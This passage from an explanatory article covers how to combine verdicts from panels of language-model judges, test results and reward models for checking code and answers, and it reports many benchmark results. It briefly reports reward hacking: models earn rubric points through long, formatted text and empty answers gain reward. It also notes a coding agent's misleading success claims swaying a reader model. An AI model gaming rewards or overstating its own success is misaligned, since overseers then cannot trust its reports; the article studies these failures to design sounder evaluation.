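|---|---|---|---|
| A number has the wrong sign, or a total doesn't match its parts | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| A breakdown, such as sales by region, doesn't match the total | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| No violation, and the agent found the reported number | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| No violation, but the agent didn't find the number | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

To combine two reports, the system multiplies each share in one report by each share in the other. "Violation" paired with "unresolved" counts towards a violation, and only "unresolved" paired with itself stays unresolved. The products of pairs whose verdicts contradict each other add up to the conflict, K. The system removes K and scales up the remaining shares so that they sum to 1.

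Suppose one agent reports, with weight 0.95, that a total doesn't match its parts, and the other finds the number but no violation, with weight 0.85. The conflict is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. The remaining weight is 0.1425 for a violation, 0.0425 for consistency and 0.0075 unresolved. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04, so the system reports a violation.

The result separates two reasons for doubt that a single probability would combine. A large unresolved share means evidence is missing, as with DoorDash's "unverified" verdict, and a large K means the evidence conflicts, as with its "uncertain" verdict. But the system also calculates a "trustworthiness" score, which is 1 minus the unresolved share. In this example the score is 0.96, even though the agents flatly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues state that the score isn't a probability of being correct, and anyone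 using it should also look at K. The system never abstains, because it divides the unresolved share between the two verdicts and chooses the one with the larger total.

The test set contained 1,000 known violations. An answer counted as correct if it gave both the reported number and the number the rules implied. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system got 87.7% right, while the checkers alone, without any language model, got 86.7%. With three of the other five models, the system did worse than the checkers alone.

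In a smaller test on 300 cases, removing the evidential combination lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 80.7% with GPT-6.1 Sol and made no difference with Sonnet. Removing the checkers lowered accuracy to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 62.0% with Sonnet. Accuracy therefore depended more on the evidence than on the rule for combining reports. With Sonnet, the rule also had few disagreements to resolve, since the two agents disagreed in only eight of the 1,000 cases in the main test.

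The fixed shares cause problems that better arithmetic can't solve. Wang and colleagues set them in advance instead of estimating them from results. In the main tests, an agent could also report a violation that the checkers had not found, and the system gave this claim the same share of belief, 0.95, as a checker's finding. With a less complete checker, allowing such claims raised Sonnet's accuracy from 69.7% to 84.3% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 68.3% to 59.7%, so the same share was clearly not appropriate for both models.

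"No violation" can also mean that a check didn't run. The program that adds up totals skips a comparison if one of the parts is missing, and may still return "ok". The agent can then assign 0.85 to "consistent" without the deciding comparison. Both agents use the same checkers, so combining two such reports counts the same omission twice and raises the share for "consistent" to almost 0.98.

The test included no compliant filings, so it can't measure how often this happens or how many false alarms the system raises. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a reported violation or tell whether 0.95 is a reasonable share.

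## When the judge with evidence is outvoted

Many panels give each judge one vote instead of weighting verdicts by likelihood ratio. The classic argument for equal votes is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies if the members of a group err independently and each is right with the same probability, greater than one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%.

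Independence between judges is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because their votes have common causes such as shared evidence. Text-only judges on a panel all read the same packet, so a misleading one can lead them all to the same wrong verdict.

One fix is to assume only that judges err independently given the evidence they share. But the theorem then requires each judge to be right more often than wrong on every packet of evidence, including the misleading ones. This requirement becomes less plausible as we account for more of what the judges share.

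Suppose text-only judges are right 80% of the time on most outputs, but only 20% of the time on the one output in ten whose fault doesn't show in the text. One such judge is right 74% of the time overall. If nine of them decide by majority vote, and their errors are independent within each group, the panel is right on 98% of the ordinary outputs and 2% of the hidden faults, or 88% overall. No panel of these judges can do better than 90%, and adding two more judges always makes the panel more likely to pass a hidden fault.

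### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, measures how much real judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets: MNLI, SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. SNLI is similar to MNLI. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses. For the first three datasets, 100 people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

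Kohli recorded each judge's verdicts as a list of ones (errors) and zeros (correct answers), then calculated the correlation between the lists for each of the 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation, φ̄, gives the effective number of votes for a panel of k judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Nine judges count as nine votes if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. On MNLI, φ̄ was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. This formula works best when all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. Dividing nine by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which doesn't assume this, gave 2.16.

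Kohli estimated how well independent judges would perform by measuring each judge's error rates at three levels of difficulty and simulating independent votes at those rates.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
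| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Reweighting the votes closed little of the gap. Dawid and Skene's procedure gave the best result of any standard method, recovering 0.8 of the missing 7.6 points on AlphaNLI, or about 11%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items recovered only 0.2 of the missing 22 points on MNLI. Kohli's limit of 11% excludes a less stable method that also uses the correlations between judges. That method closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

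The simulated accuracies may be an unfair target, because some items have no clear answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. Some shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain all the overlap in errors, since the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

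Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem either. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. The effective number of votes on MNLI fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, and to 1.94 when Kohli instead asked all nine judges to reason step by step.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also concludes that the size of a jury matters less than the dependence between its judges' errors. It models correlated votes with a beta-binomial distribution, in which all judges have the same chance of being right on a given item, but that chance varies from item to item. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the model predicts that the majority will be right 73% of the time, compared with 84%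 if the judges were independent.

Small panels can still be useful. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026) found that panels of three different models reduced average bias by 37.0% in sentiment ratings and 34.6% in toxicity ratings, compared with a single judge. Using more than three judges brought little further benefit.

### Replacing one ballot with a test result

A test result should add more than another reader's opinion because it comes from a different source. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested this with a panel of seven text-only judges that read 3,241 solutions to programming problems from the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks. A solution counted as correct if it passed the full test suite. Shu then ran only the first 20% of the tests on each solution and replaced one judge's vote with the result.

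When all votes count equally, this replacement can change the verdict only if the vote was 4–3, because it changes only one ballot. A 5–2 vote can narrow to 4–3, but the majority stays the same. Only 525 of the votes (16.2%) were 4–3.

The same limit applies when four judges read a patch and a fifth runs the tests. If the tests fail, the tester's vote decides the outcome only when the readers split 2–2. Suppose the fault is hidden, so each reader independently approves the patch 80% of the time. The readers then split evenly in 15% of cases and outvote the tester in 82%. The tester is least likely to affect the verdict when the readers have missed the fault, which is when the test result is most needed.

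Shu compared several ways to use the test result:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven judges, majority vote | 82.4% |
| Test result replaces a random judge | 84.3% |
| Test result replaces a judge from the majority | 85.6% |
| Most accurate single judge | 87.2% |
| Test result alone | 87.6% |

Replacing a random judge raised accuracy on the 4–3 votes by 11.2 percentage points and had no effect on the other votes. A 4–3 vote can flip only if the replaced judge belongs to the majority, so under random replacement some test results cannot change the outcome. Always replacing a majority judge lets the test result decide every 4–3 vote, which raises accuracy on those votes from 62.1% to 81.7%. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors came from votes with wider margins, which replacing one judge could not reverse.

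Replacing a judge with the test result barely changed the effective number of votes, from 2.61 to 2.57. Shu points out that an average over all cases can hide a benefit that occurs in only a few of them.

Most of this gain probably came from undoing excessive rejections rather than from finding faults. In the 4–3 votes, the panel rejected 33.7% of the correct solutions and accepted 53.6% of the faulty ones. Together with the panel's accuracy, these rates imply that about 79% of the solutions were correct. Accepting every solution without running a test would therefore have been right about that often, only three percentage points below following the test result.

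The tests were also part of the full suite that defined the correct answer, so they could never reject a solution labelled correct. Shu warns that the results may not carry over to independent checks, which can raise false alarms.

A third benchmark, LiveCodeBench, gives stronger evidence for the value of the tests. Accepting every solution would have been right about 70% of the time, while the partial test result was right 99.3% of the time. Replacing a random judge raised accuracy on close votes by 23.3 points. This estimate is based on only 113 close votes, and the tests were again part of the suite that defined the answer.

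### A dissenter with the same evidence

A majority can also outvote a judge who has the same evidence but has read it more carefully. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied this in fact-checking, where a judge can call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N95 use by patients with lung disease. The benchmark's label was "conflicting", but the panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

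The panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini decided by majority vote. All three read the same evidence, which human annotators had collected. Of 150 claims labelled "conflicting", the panel wrongly took a side on 28. Xu had complete votes for 27 of these. In 14, all three judges chose the same side. In the other 13, two judges chose a side and outvoted the third, which had not.

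Xu also tried a rule that lets the panel take a side only if no judge reports a conflict:

| Measure | Majority vote | Any report of conflict blocks a one-sided verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the 150 conflicting claims | 0.773 | 0.893 |
| Conflicting claims on which the panel took a side | 28 | 15 |
| Accuracy on 100 clear claims | 0.780 | 0.670 |

The rule prevented 13 wrongly one-sided verdicts but lost 11 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common conflicting claims are. They made up more than half of the test set, and a fact-checker who sees a smaller share of them would lose more correct verdicts for each error prevented.

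The benchmark's labels are uncertain. Two reviewers independently examined 20 claims to decide which should stay marked as conflicting. One picked three and the other picked two, with no overlap. Xu did not complete the planned larger review, so in some cases both the outvoted judge and the benchmark label may have been wrong.

### One finding against any number of opinions

A judge with a verified finding has a stronger case than a judge who only reads the shared evidence differently. The argument that such a finding should outrank any number of opinions goes like this:

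1. The finding is accurate.
2. It bears on the criterion.
3. The other judges did not have it.
4. They would have changed their verdicts if they had known it.
5. Therefore the panel should follow the finding, however many judges disagree.

The conclusion needs a stronger second premise, that the finding settles the verdict. A program's measured speed may be relevant to its quality without deciding whether the program is good enough. A finding settles the verdict only if it shows that the output fails a requirement or meets all of them. If an accurate finding does this, as the word count did for the eucalyptus poem, the panel can follow it without knowing what the other judges knew or would have done.

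The third and fourth premises matter when the finding might be wrong. Suppose a test fails because it requires a function name that the task never mentioned, as some tests in SWE-bench Verified did. If three judges read the failure log and still approve the patch, they may have noticed the problem with the test, so their approvals are evidence about whether to trust the finding. Their approvals would be much weaker evidence if they had never seen the log.

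The fourth premise is a prediction about what the judges would do, and a record of their votes can't confirm it. Judges can have the decisive evidence and fail to use it. In another of Xu's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra had to list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. It still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. If the judges would have kept their verdicts, the panel needs to know why, because a flaw in the test is a reason to doubt the finding and a judge's failure to use the evidence isn't.

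A fallible finding can outweigh a very large panel of readers. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, odds of ten to one. To overturn a unanimous verdict with those odds, a finding would have to be more than ten times as likely to occur when the panel is wrong as when it is right. Adding judges would not raise this threshold much, because at the same average correlation the effective number of votes cannot exceed 2.6.

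This is a rough guide, because the odds come from one language task and the calculation assumes the finding's errors are independent of the panel's. The tool-using judge's flag in the earlier worked example had a likelihood ratio of 47.5 and would clear the threshold, while DeepSeek's flag on AJ-Bench's file tasks had a ratio of about 5.7 and would fall below it.

### Letting any judge object

A veto rule keeps a lone judge from being outvoted, but it also lets a single mistaken judge block a good output. If five judges each independently reject 5% of good outputs, the rule will reject 23% of good outputs. With fourteen judges, it will reject 51%.

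Requiring several objections reduces this drawback. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule with fourteen language models that judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. The panel rejected a piece of feedback if at least four models called it invalid.

| Measure | Majority vote | Four objections block acceptance |
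|---|---|---|
| Invalid feedback caught | 19.2% | 30.9% |
| Largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback | 4.8 points | 2.8 points |

The veto rule was also less sensitive to missing verdicts. The judges failed to give a usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, and the majority rule treated feedback as invalid if fewer than eight judges approved it. The majority rule's largest error was 14.8 points until Jain and colleagues repaired most of the missing verdicts. The repairs hardly changed the veto rule's error, because that rule counted only explicit objections.

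Even with the veto, the panel accepted 69% of the invalid feedback. A veto works only if enough judges notice the problem, and these judges missed many of the same problems. The rule also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. If each judge had wrongly rejected 5% of it independently, four or more would have rejected the same item only 0.4% of the time, so their wrong rejections probably overlapped too.

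Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, and another task might need a different one. They estimated each model's share of valid feedback more accurately, to within 1.2 points, by correcting for how often each judge wrongly accepts or rejects feedback. But this correction only adjusts a model's overall score, so it can't identify which pieces of feedback are invalid.

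### Counting only judges with evidence

A panel can ignore judges who have no evidence instead of giving every judge a veto. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that uses this rule to correct news summaries. The system splits a summary into claims and collects evidence for each one from the original article, Wikipedia and a web search. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, then rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim.

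The system averages the ratings of the judges that received evidence and revises a claim only if the average is above 0.5. If no judge has evidence, the claim gets 0.5, so the system leaves it unchanged, just as it would if the evidence supported the claim.

In practice, the rule rarely separates a judge with evidence from one without. Both judges receive the same collection of evidence, so an empty search would exclude both. The collection also includes the original article whenever it is available, as it was throughout the test. The rule requires only that a judge received some text, so a judge given an irrelevant web page still counts as having evidence.

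Averaging can also cancel a correct finding. If one judge sees a clear contradiction and gives a rating of 0.9, while the other misses it and gives 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the claim stays in the summary.

Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 summaries, 57 of which contained a deliberate error. The system changed only a few summaries, and the average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. When they replaced the model that extracts and rewrites the claims, the system made no changes at all. The test therefore provides little evidence for the exclusion rule, and none about panels in which only some judges have evidence.

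### Comparing the rules on one panel

The panel of four readers and one tester shows how the rules differ. Suppose each reader approves 70% of good outputs, 30% of outputs with visible faults and 80% of those with hidden faults. The tester again flags 95% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones. If errors are independent within each group, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Good outputs rejected | Visible faults accepted | Hidden faults accepted |
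|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all five | 9% | 10% | 83% |
| Any judge can veto | 76% | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| Only the tester's verdict counts | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| The tester can veto; otherwise the majority decides | 10% | 2% | 5% |

The majority rule accepts most of the hidden faults because the readers outvote the tester. Letting any judge veto an output catches nearly all faults but rejects three quarters of the good outputs. Letting only the tester veto avoids both problems, and rejects only about one more in every hundred good outputs than the majority rule does.

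Counting only the tester's verdict rejects even fewer good outputs than the tester's veto does, because the readers cause most of the veto's wrong rejections by rejecting good outputs that have passed the tests. But it also lets more visible faults through. The tester misses 5% of visible faults, and the readers would catch about two thirds of those.

The veto should depend on what the judge found, not on its role. A tester whose test runner crashed should lose the veto for that case, and a passed test shouldn't automatically override the readers' objections.

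## Combining test results with a reader's assessment

If every good patch passes the tests and every faulty one fails, a text-only judge's opinion adds no information about which patches are good. Real tests fall short of this because they may not cover everything that matters, and they may give several patches the same result when a developer has to choose one.

A reader can help break a tie in test scores only when the tied patches include both correct and faulty ones. If five patches share the top score and two of them are correct, a random pick is right 40% of the time, and a reader may do better. Thorough tests can leave ties too, but if all the tied patches are correct, any choice will do. Even incomplete tests can separate patches, for example when a correct patch passes nine tests and a faulty one passes six.

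A common measure of this ability is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a reader scores a random good output above a random bad one. When a good patch and a faulty one tie by passing the same number of tests, the reader's chance of choosing the good one is the AUC for such pairs. Developers should measure AUC on tied pairs, because the faulty patches in them are probably harder to spot than ordinary faulty patches.

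### R2E-Gym's testing agent and reader

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined tests with a reader to choose among a coding agent's attempts at the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 34.4% of the problems with a single attempt. When it made 26 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the problems, so no method of choosing among them could score higher.

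A second model, the testing agent, explores the project's repository and reads its existing tests. It writes a script of ten new tests to reproduce the bug and cover unusual inputs. The system runs these tests on every candidate patch. It also runs the project's regression tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken anything that used to work.

The reader is a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful. It receives the task, the full record of the attempt and the final patch, and predicts YES or NO. Its score E is the probability it gives to YES, divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The reader runs nothing itself, but the record includes the output of the coding agent's commands, which may include test results.

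The system calculates a test score T and a combined score H for each patch k:

Tₖ = the number of new tests passed, if no other candidate passes more regression tests; otherwise 0

Hₖ = Topₙ(Eₖ) + Tₖ

Topₙ(Eₖ) equals Eₖ if the reader's score is among the n highest, and −∞ otherwise. The system selects the patch with the highest H. In practice, it shortlists patches by the reader's score before it compares regression results.

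T is a whole number and E lies between 0 and 1, so among shortlisted patches the reader's score only breaks ties. But the reader also selects the shortlist, so a patch left off it loses regardless of its test results.

Suppose there are four patches, all of which pass every regression test, and n is 3:

| Patch | New tests passed | Reader's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.62 | 8.62 |
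| B | 8 | 0.91 | 8.91 |
| C | 6 | 0.97 | 6.97 |
| D | 9 | 0.15 | −∞ |

B wins under the formula. D would win on the tests alone, and C would win on the reader's assessment alone. Without the shortlist, D would win with 9.15. If B had failed a regression test that the others passed, its test score would have fallen to 0 and A would have won.

### What each part contributed

Jain, Singh and colleagues tested the parts separately and together:

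| Method of choosing among 26 attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reader alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Reader with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Reader with all tests, no shortlist | 49.8% |
| Full formula | 51.0% |

Tests alone raised the score by 9.3 points over a single attempt, and the reader alone raised it by 8.4. Together they raised it by 16.6, almost the sum of the two, so each seems to have corrected mistakes that the other missed. More than half of the improvement over the reader alone came from the projects' existing regression tests. The shortlist added 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500.

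The new tests often left ties. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the good patches from the faulty ones. This measure is strict, because a test that good patches pass doesn't count if even one faulty patch passes it too. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning that a faulty patch passed and the correct ones failed. Jain, Singh and colleagues think the shortlist helped by keeping poor patches from benefiting from such tests.

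The reader had a different weakness. In one case, it accepted a faulty patch while attending heavily to the coding agent's claims of success, such as "Great! The fix works." When the researchers trained a reader on the final patches alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They took this as evidence that a reader given the full record relied on misleading cues in it. But removing only the agent's written thoughts lowered the result to 41.4%, so most of the record's value may have come from the actions and tool outputs, which are legitimate evidence.

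Later systems have scored higher. In *SWE-World* (2026), a stronger coding agent solved 55.0% of the same benchmark with one attempt. R2E-Gym's reader raised this to 59.4% by choosing among eight attempts, and a newer reader, which predicts a test report before it decides, raised it to 68.2%. Developers still combine tests with readers, and *LatentSift* (2026) builds on such hybrids to try to make them use fewer tokens.

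### SWE-RM's case for a better reader

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-RM* that tests alone are not a sufficient guide because they tie too often, leaving no way to choose between two attempts that both pass or both fail. They trained a reader, also called SWE-RM, on about 100,000 attempts and compared it with earlier methods, including the DeepSWE project's improved versions of R2E-Gym's testing agent and reader. Two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, made 32 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified.

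| Method of choosing | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| DeepSWE's tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE's reader | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

DeepSWE's tests hardly improved on a single attempt by the stronger model, while SWE-RM improved on it by more than seven points. SWE-RM learned from labels produced by running tests, so this doesn't show that reading can replace testing. The comparison also didn't include SWE-RM combined with tests, which might have done better than SWE-RM alone.

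Some of SWE-RM's advantage over older readers comes from its ability to read longer records, up to 256,000 tokens. When limited to 32,000 tokens, the same as R2E-Gym's reader, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and its result with Max fell from 74.4% to 67.4%. A reader may misjudge an attempt simply because the record exceeds its limit.

### Ranking and calibration

A reader can choose well and still give misleading scores. Its scores are calibrated if attempts that score 0.9 succeed 90% of the time, those that score 0.6 succeed 60% of the time, and so on. Shum and colleagues measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the scores into ten bins and calculate:

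ECE = Σ (share of attempts in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average score in the bin|

If attempts in a bin have an average score of 0.9 but only 60% succeed, the bin's error is 0.3. SWE-RM had an ECE of about 0.05 for both coding models, while DeepSWE's reader had an ECE of 0.12 for Flash and 0.14 for Max.

Calibration doesn't affect a choice based on the highest score. Halving every score would ruin a reader's calibration without changing which patch scores highest. Calibration matters when the scores are used as training rewards, because their size then affects how strongly the model learns from each attempt.

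Shum and colleagues compared two readers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was steady with one reader but became unstable and collapsed with the other. The reader with steady training had an AUC 0.095 higher and a calibration error about one third as large. But the two readers also had different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether ranking, calibration or something else caused the collapse.

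AUC can also mislead when researchers calculate it across all problems at once. On Max's attempts, SWE-RM had an AUC of 0.768 and an older reader, the SWE-Gym verifier, had 0.752. Yet SWE-RM chose a correct patch on 74.6% of problems and the older reader on 65.4%. A reader can raise its overall AUC by giving higher scores to attempts at easy problems, but this doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same problem.

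The right measure depends on how a developer uses the reader. R2E-Gym's formula only needs the reader to rank patches correctly within a problem, so a poorly calibrated reader can still break ties well. A panel that converts scores into likelihood ratios, or accepts every patch above a fixed score, needs calibration too. A developer could also have the reader compare tied patches directly. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such comparisons do not need calibrated scores but require more calls to the judge.

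### Tests and a reader in one reward

Shum and colleagues also used SWE-RM's score, s, together with tests as a training reward:

- 1 + s if the tests show that the attempt resolved the issue
- 0 + s if the attempt finished but did not resolve it
- −0.5 + s if the attempt did not finish

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a resolved attempt gets between 1 and 2, and a finished but unsuccessful one gets between 0 and 1. The reader's score can therefore distinguish between two failures without ranking either above a success. However, an unfinished attempt can outrank a finished but unsuccessful one. For example, an unfinished attempt with a reader's score of 0.8 gets 0.3, which is more than a finished but unsuccessful attempt gets with a reader's score of 0.2.

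A model trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, compared with 51.8% for a model trained on test results alone. The combined reward also gave the best results on four other benchmarks. On Terminal Bench, for example, it gave 32.5%, compared with 31.3% for SWE-RM alone and 30.0% for tests alone, while training with a reward from a poorly calibrated reader gave only 15.0%.

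### Readers that predict test results

Some judges try to predict test results without running the tests. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 decide whether a patch would produce the same test results as a reference solution. The model could explore the repository and read the tests, but not run the project's code. On 200 patches, half of them correct, it was right 87.0% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 93.0% with a template that made it state its premises and trace the code for each test.

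In an example from the web framework Django, a patch used `format()` to shorten a year to two digits. A judge with an ordinary prompt assumed this was Python's built-in function and expected the patch to work. With the template, the judge searched the file and found that Django had defined its own `format()`, which expects a date rather than a number, so the patch would crash.

Such a judge is useful when tests are difficult or expensive to run. Once the tests have run properly, the judge's prediction adds no information beyond their results.

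The readers in R2E-Gym and SWE-RM remain useful alongside generated tests because they learned to recognise attempts likely to pass a project's own tests, which may cover different behaviour. However, their training labels came from test results, and a reader can't learn from such labels about qualities that no test measures, like clear documentation.

According to *Dockerless* (2026), trained readers that score software patches generally didn't inspect the repository. The paper's own judge explores the repository with tools before scoring a patch, so it can gather some of the missing context without running the program.

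### Adding checks to a preference score

The same problem arises with ordinary written answers, where a judge may prefer a fluent response that breaks an instruction. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add correctness checks to a conventional reward model's score:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the preference score for answer y to request x, and each aᵢ is the result of a check. The weights λ and wᵢ are all 1. A language model, the router, selects the checks for each request. One check writes and runs Python code to test requirements such as length or format, and its score is the share of requirements the answer meets. Another looks for factual differences between two answers, gathers evidence, and scores each answer on that evidence.

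The system averaged 72.5% with GPT-4o mini running the checks, over three benchmarks in which a judge chooses between two answers. The reward model alone averaged 56.5%. When Peng and colleagues replaced both checks with direct scores from GPT-4o mini, the average fell to about 58%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the checking procedures rather than from adding another model's opinion.

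The fact check is weaker evidence than its name suggests because, by default, it relies only on what the language model learned in training. Adding web search lowered the overall score to 70.3%, perhaps because some search results were irrelevant. The code check helped more clearly. Replacing it with a direct score lowered accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark from 75.5% to 60.4%.

### When style makes up for a failed check

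A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Suppose a request has four requirements and preference scores lie between 0 and 1:

| Answer | Preference score | Requirements met | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 0.9 | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 1.65 |
| Plain | 0.5 | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 1.50 |

The polished answer wins even though it breaks a requirement. Doubling the weight of the check would reverse this result, but a larger difference in style could reverse it again. The scale of the preference score also matters, because a reward model's raw scores need not lie between 0 and 1. R2E-Gym's formula avoids this problem on its shortlist because the reader's score can vary by no more than the value of one test.

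Training makes the problem worse because a model can learn to earn whichever points are easiest. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that only 8.6% of the weight in the rubrics it examined went to criteria that penalise errors or forbidden content. Most of the rest rewarded an answer for including something, and a model can meet the style criteria among these by writing long, heavily formatted text. Training on such rubrics coincided with more incorrect claims, but the evidence is correlational.

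Adding scores together can reward an empty answer. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a reward for a document-reading model. Some parts of the reward returned a fixed middle score when there was nothing to compare, so an empty answer earned a quarter of the total. The developers changed these parts to return zero.

### Ranking correctness first

A developer can avoid this trade by ranking outputs by correctness and using style only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly trains a model to be concise by making the reward for brevity depend on correctness, so a short wrong answer can't score highly. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) also recommends making the reward depend on correctness when a model learns to exploit a sum of several objectives.

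Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give a formula for this approach. For each maths problem, a checker passes or fails several answers. The method then takes the reward model's scores within each group and rescales them, so that u is 0 for the lowest score and 1 for the highest:

- Failed answers get −α + 2αu, which lies between −α and α.
- Passed answers get (1 − β) + 2βu, which lies between 1 − β and 1 + β.

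Every passed answer ranks above every failed one only if α + β is less than 1. With both set to 0.2, failed answers get at most 0.2 and passed answers at least 0.8. With both set to 0.6, a failed answer can get 0.6 while a passed one gets only 0.4. Tao and colleagues allow values up to 1, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee the ranking.

A small model trained with this method scored 66.3% on problems whose answers are hard to verify, compared with 57.1% when trained with the checker alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. The full method also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely, so the ranking may not account for all of the gain.

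Rescaling can exaggerate trivial differences. If two answers pass the tests and get almost identical scores from the reward model, the method still moves them to opposite ends of the range for passing answers. This is harmless when any correct answer will do, but in training it can teach a model preferences based on noise.

A more serious objection is that the checker may be wrong. The checker that Tao and colleagues used for checker-only training passed only 38.6% of the correct answers in a set of 750 answers to problems chosen because they were hard to verify. It often rejected answers in an unexpected format. Ranking answers by correctness first then places a correct answer that the checker rejected below every answer it passed.

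This mistake may do little damage when the goal is to choose a single answer. When the same checker passed an answer, it was right 96.1% of the time, so the top-ranked answer is usually correct if at least one passes. If none passes, the reward model can still choose among the rejected ones. The mistake matters more in training, where the model being trained gets a low reward for a correct answer.

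When answers are ranked by test results first, false passes harm selection more than false failures do, because a wrong answer that passes ranks above every correct answer that fails. A developer should therefore find out how often wrong answers pass before ranking this way. If they pass often, the reader should be able to reject them, as it can through R2E-Gym's shortlist.

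## Sharing evidence instead of votes

Two judges review a patch that adds a timer to a program. One reads the new function and sees that it returns milliseconds. The other reads the code that calls the function, in a different file, and sees that it expects seconds. Neither fact is a fault by itself, because either unit would work if both files used it. Together they show that the program will wait a thousand times too long.

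Suppose 90% of such patches use the same unit in both files, whichever unit it is. A judge who has seen only one file can do no better than give the patch a 90% chance of being good and approve it. Both judges therefore approve every patch, so two approvals have a likelihood ratio of 1, and no weighting, averaging or veto rule can use them to tell good patches from faulty ones. The panel accepts every faulty patch, but it can catch them all if the judges tell each other which unit they saw.

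The judges could convey the facts through their verdicts if they agreed on a code, such as approving only when the unit is seconds, but that is just another way to share the facts. In milder cases, each fact raises some doubt, and a rule for combining verdicts can add the doubts together. But the rule can't account for whether the facts interact, so it treats a patch with two harmless oddities the same as one whose oddities combine to cause a fault.

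### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. The facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, but the facts known to only one member each reveal the right one when the group combines them. Stasser and Titus studied it in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), with groups that had to choose between political candidates.

A small example has three voters and two candidates. Candidate A has four strengths and candidate B has three. Every voter knows all three of B's strengths but only two of A's, one that everyone knows and one that nobody else does. Together the voters know all four of A's strengths, which make A the better candidate, but each voter knows of more strengths for B, so they all vote for B.

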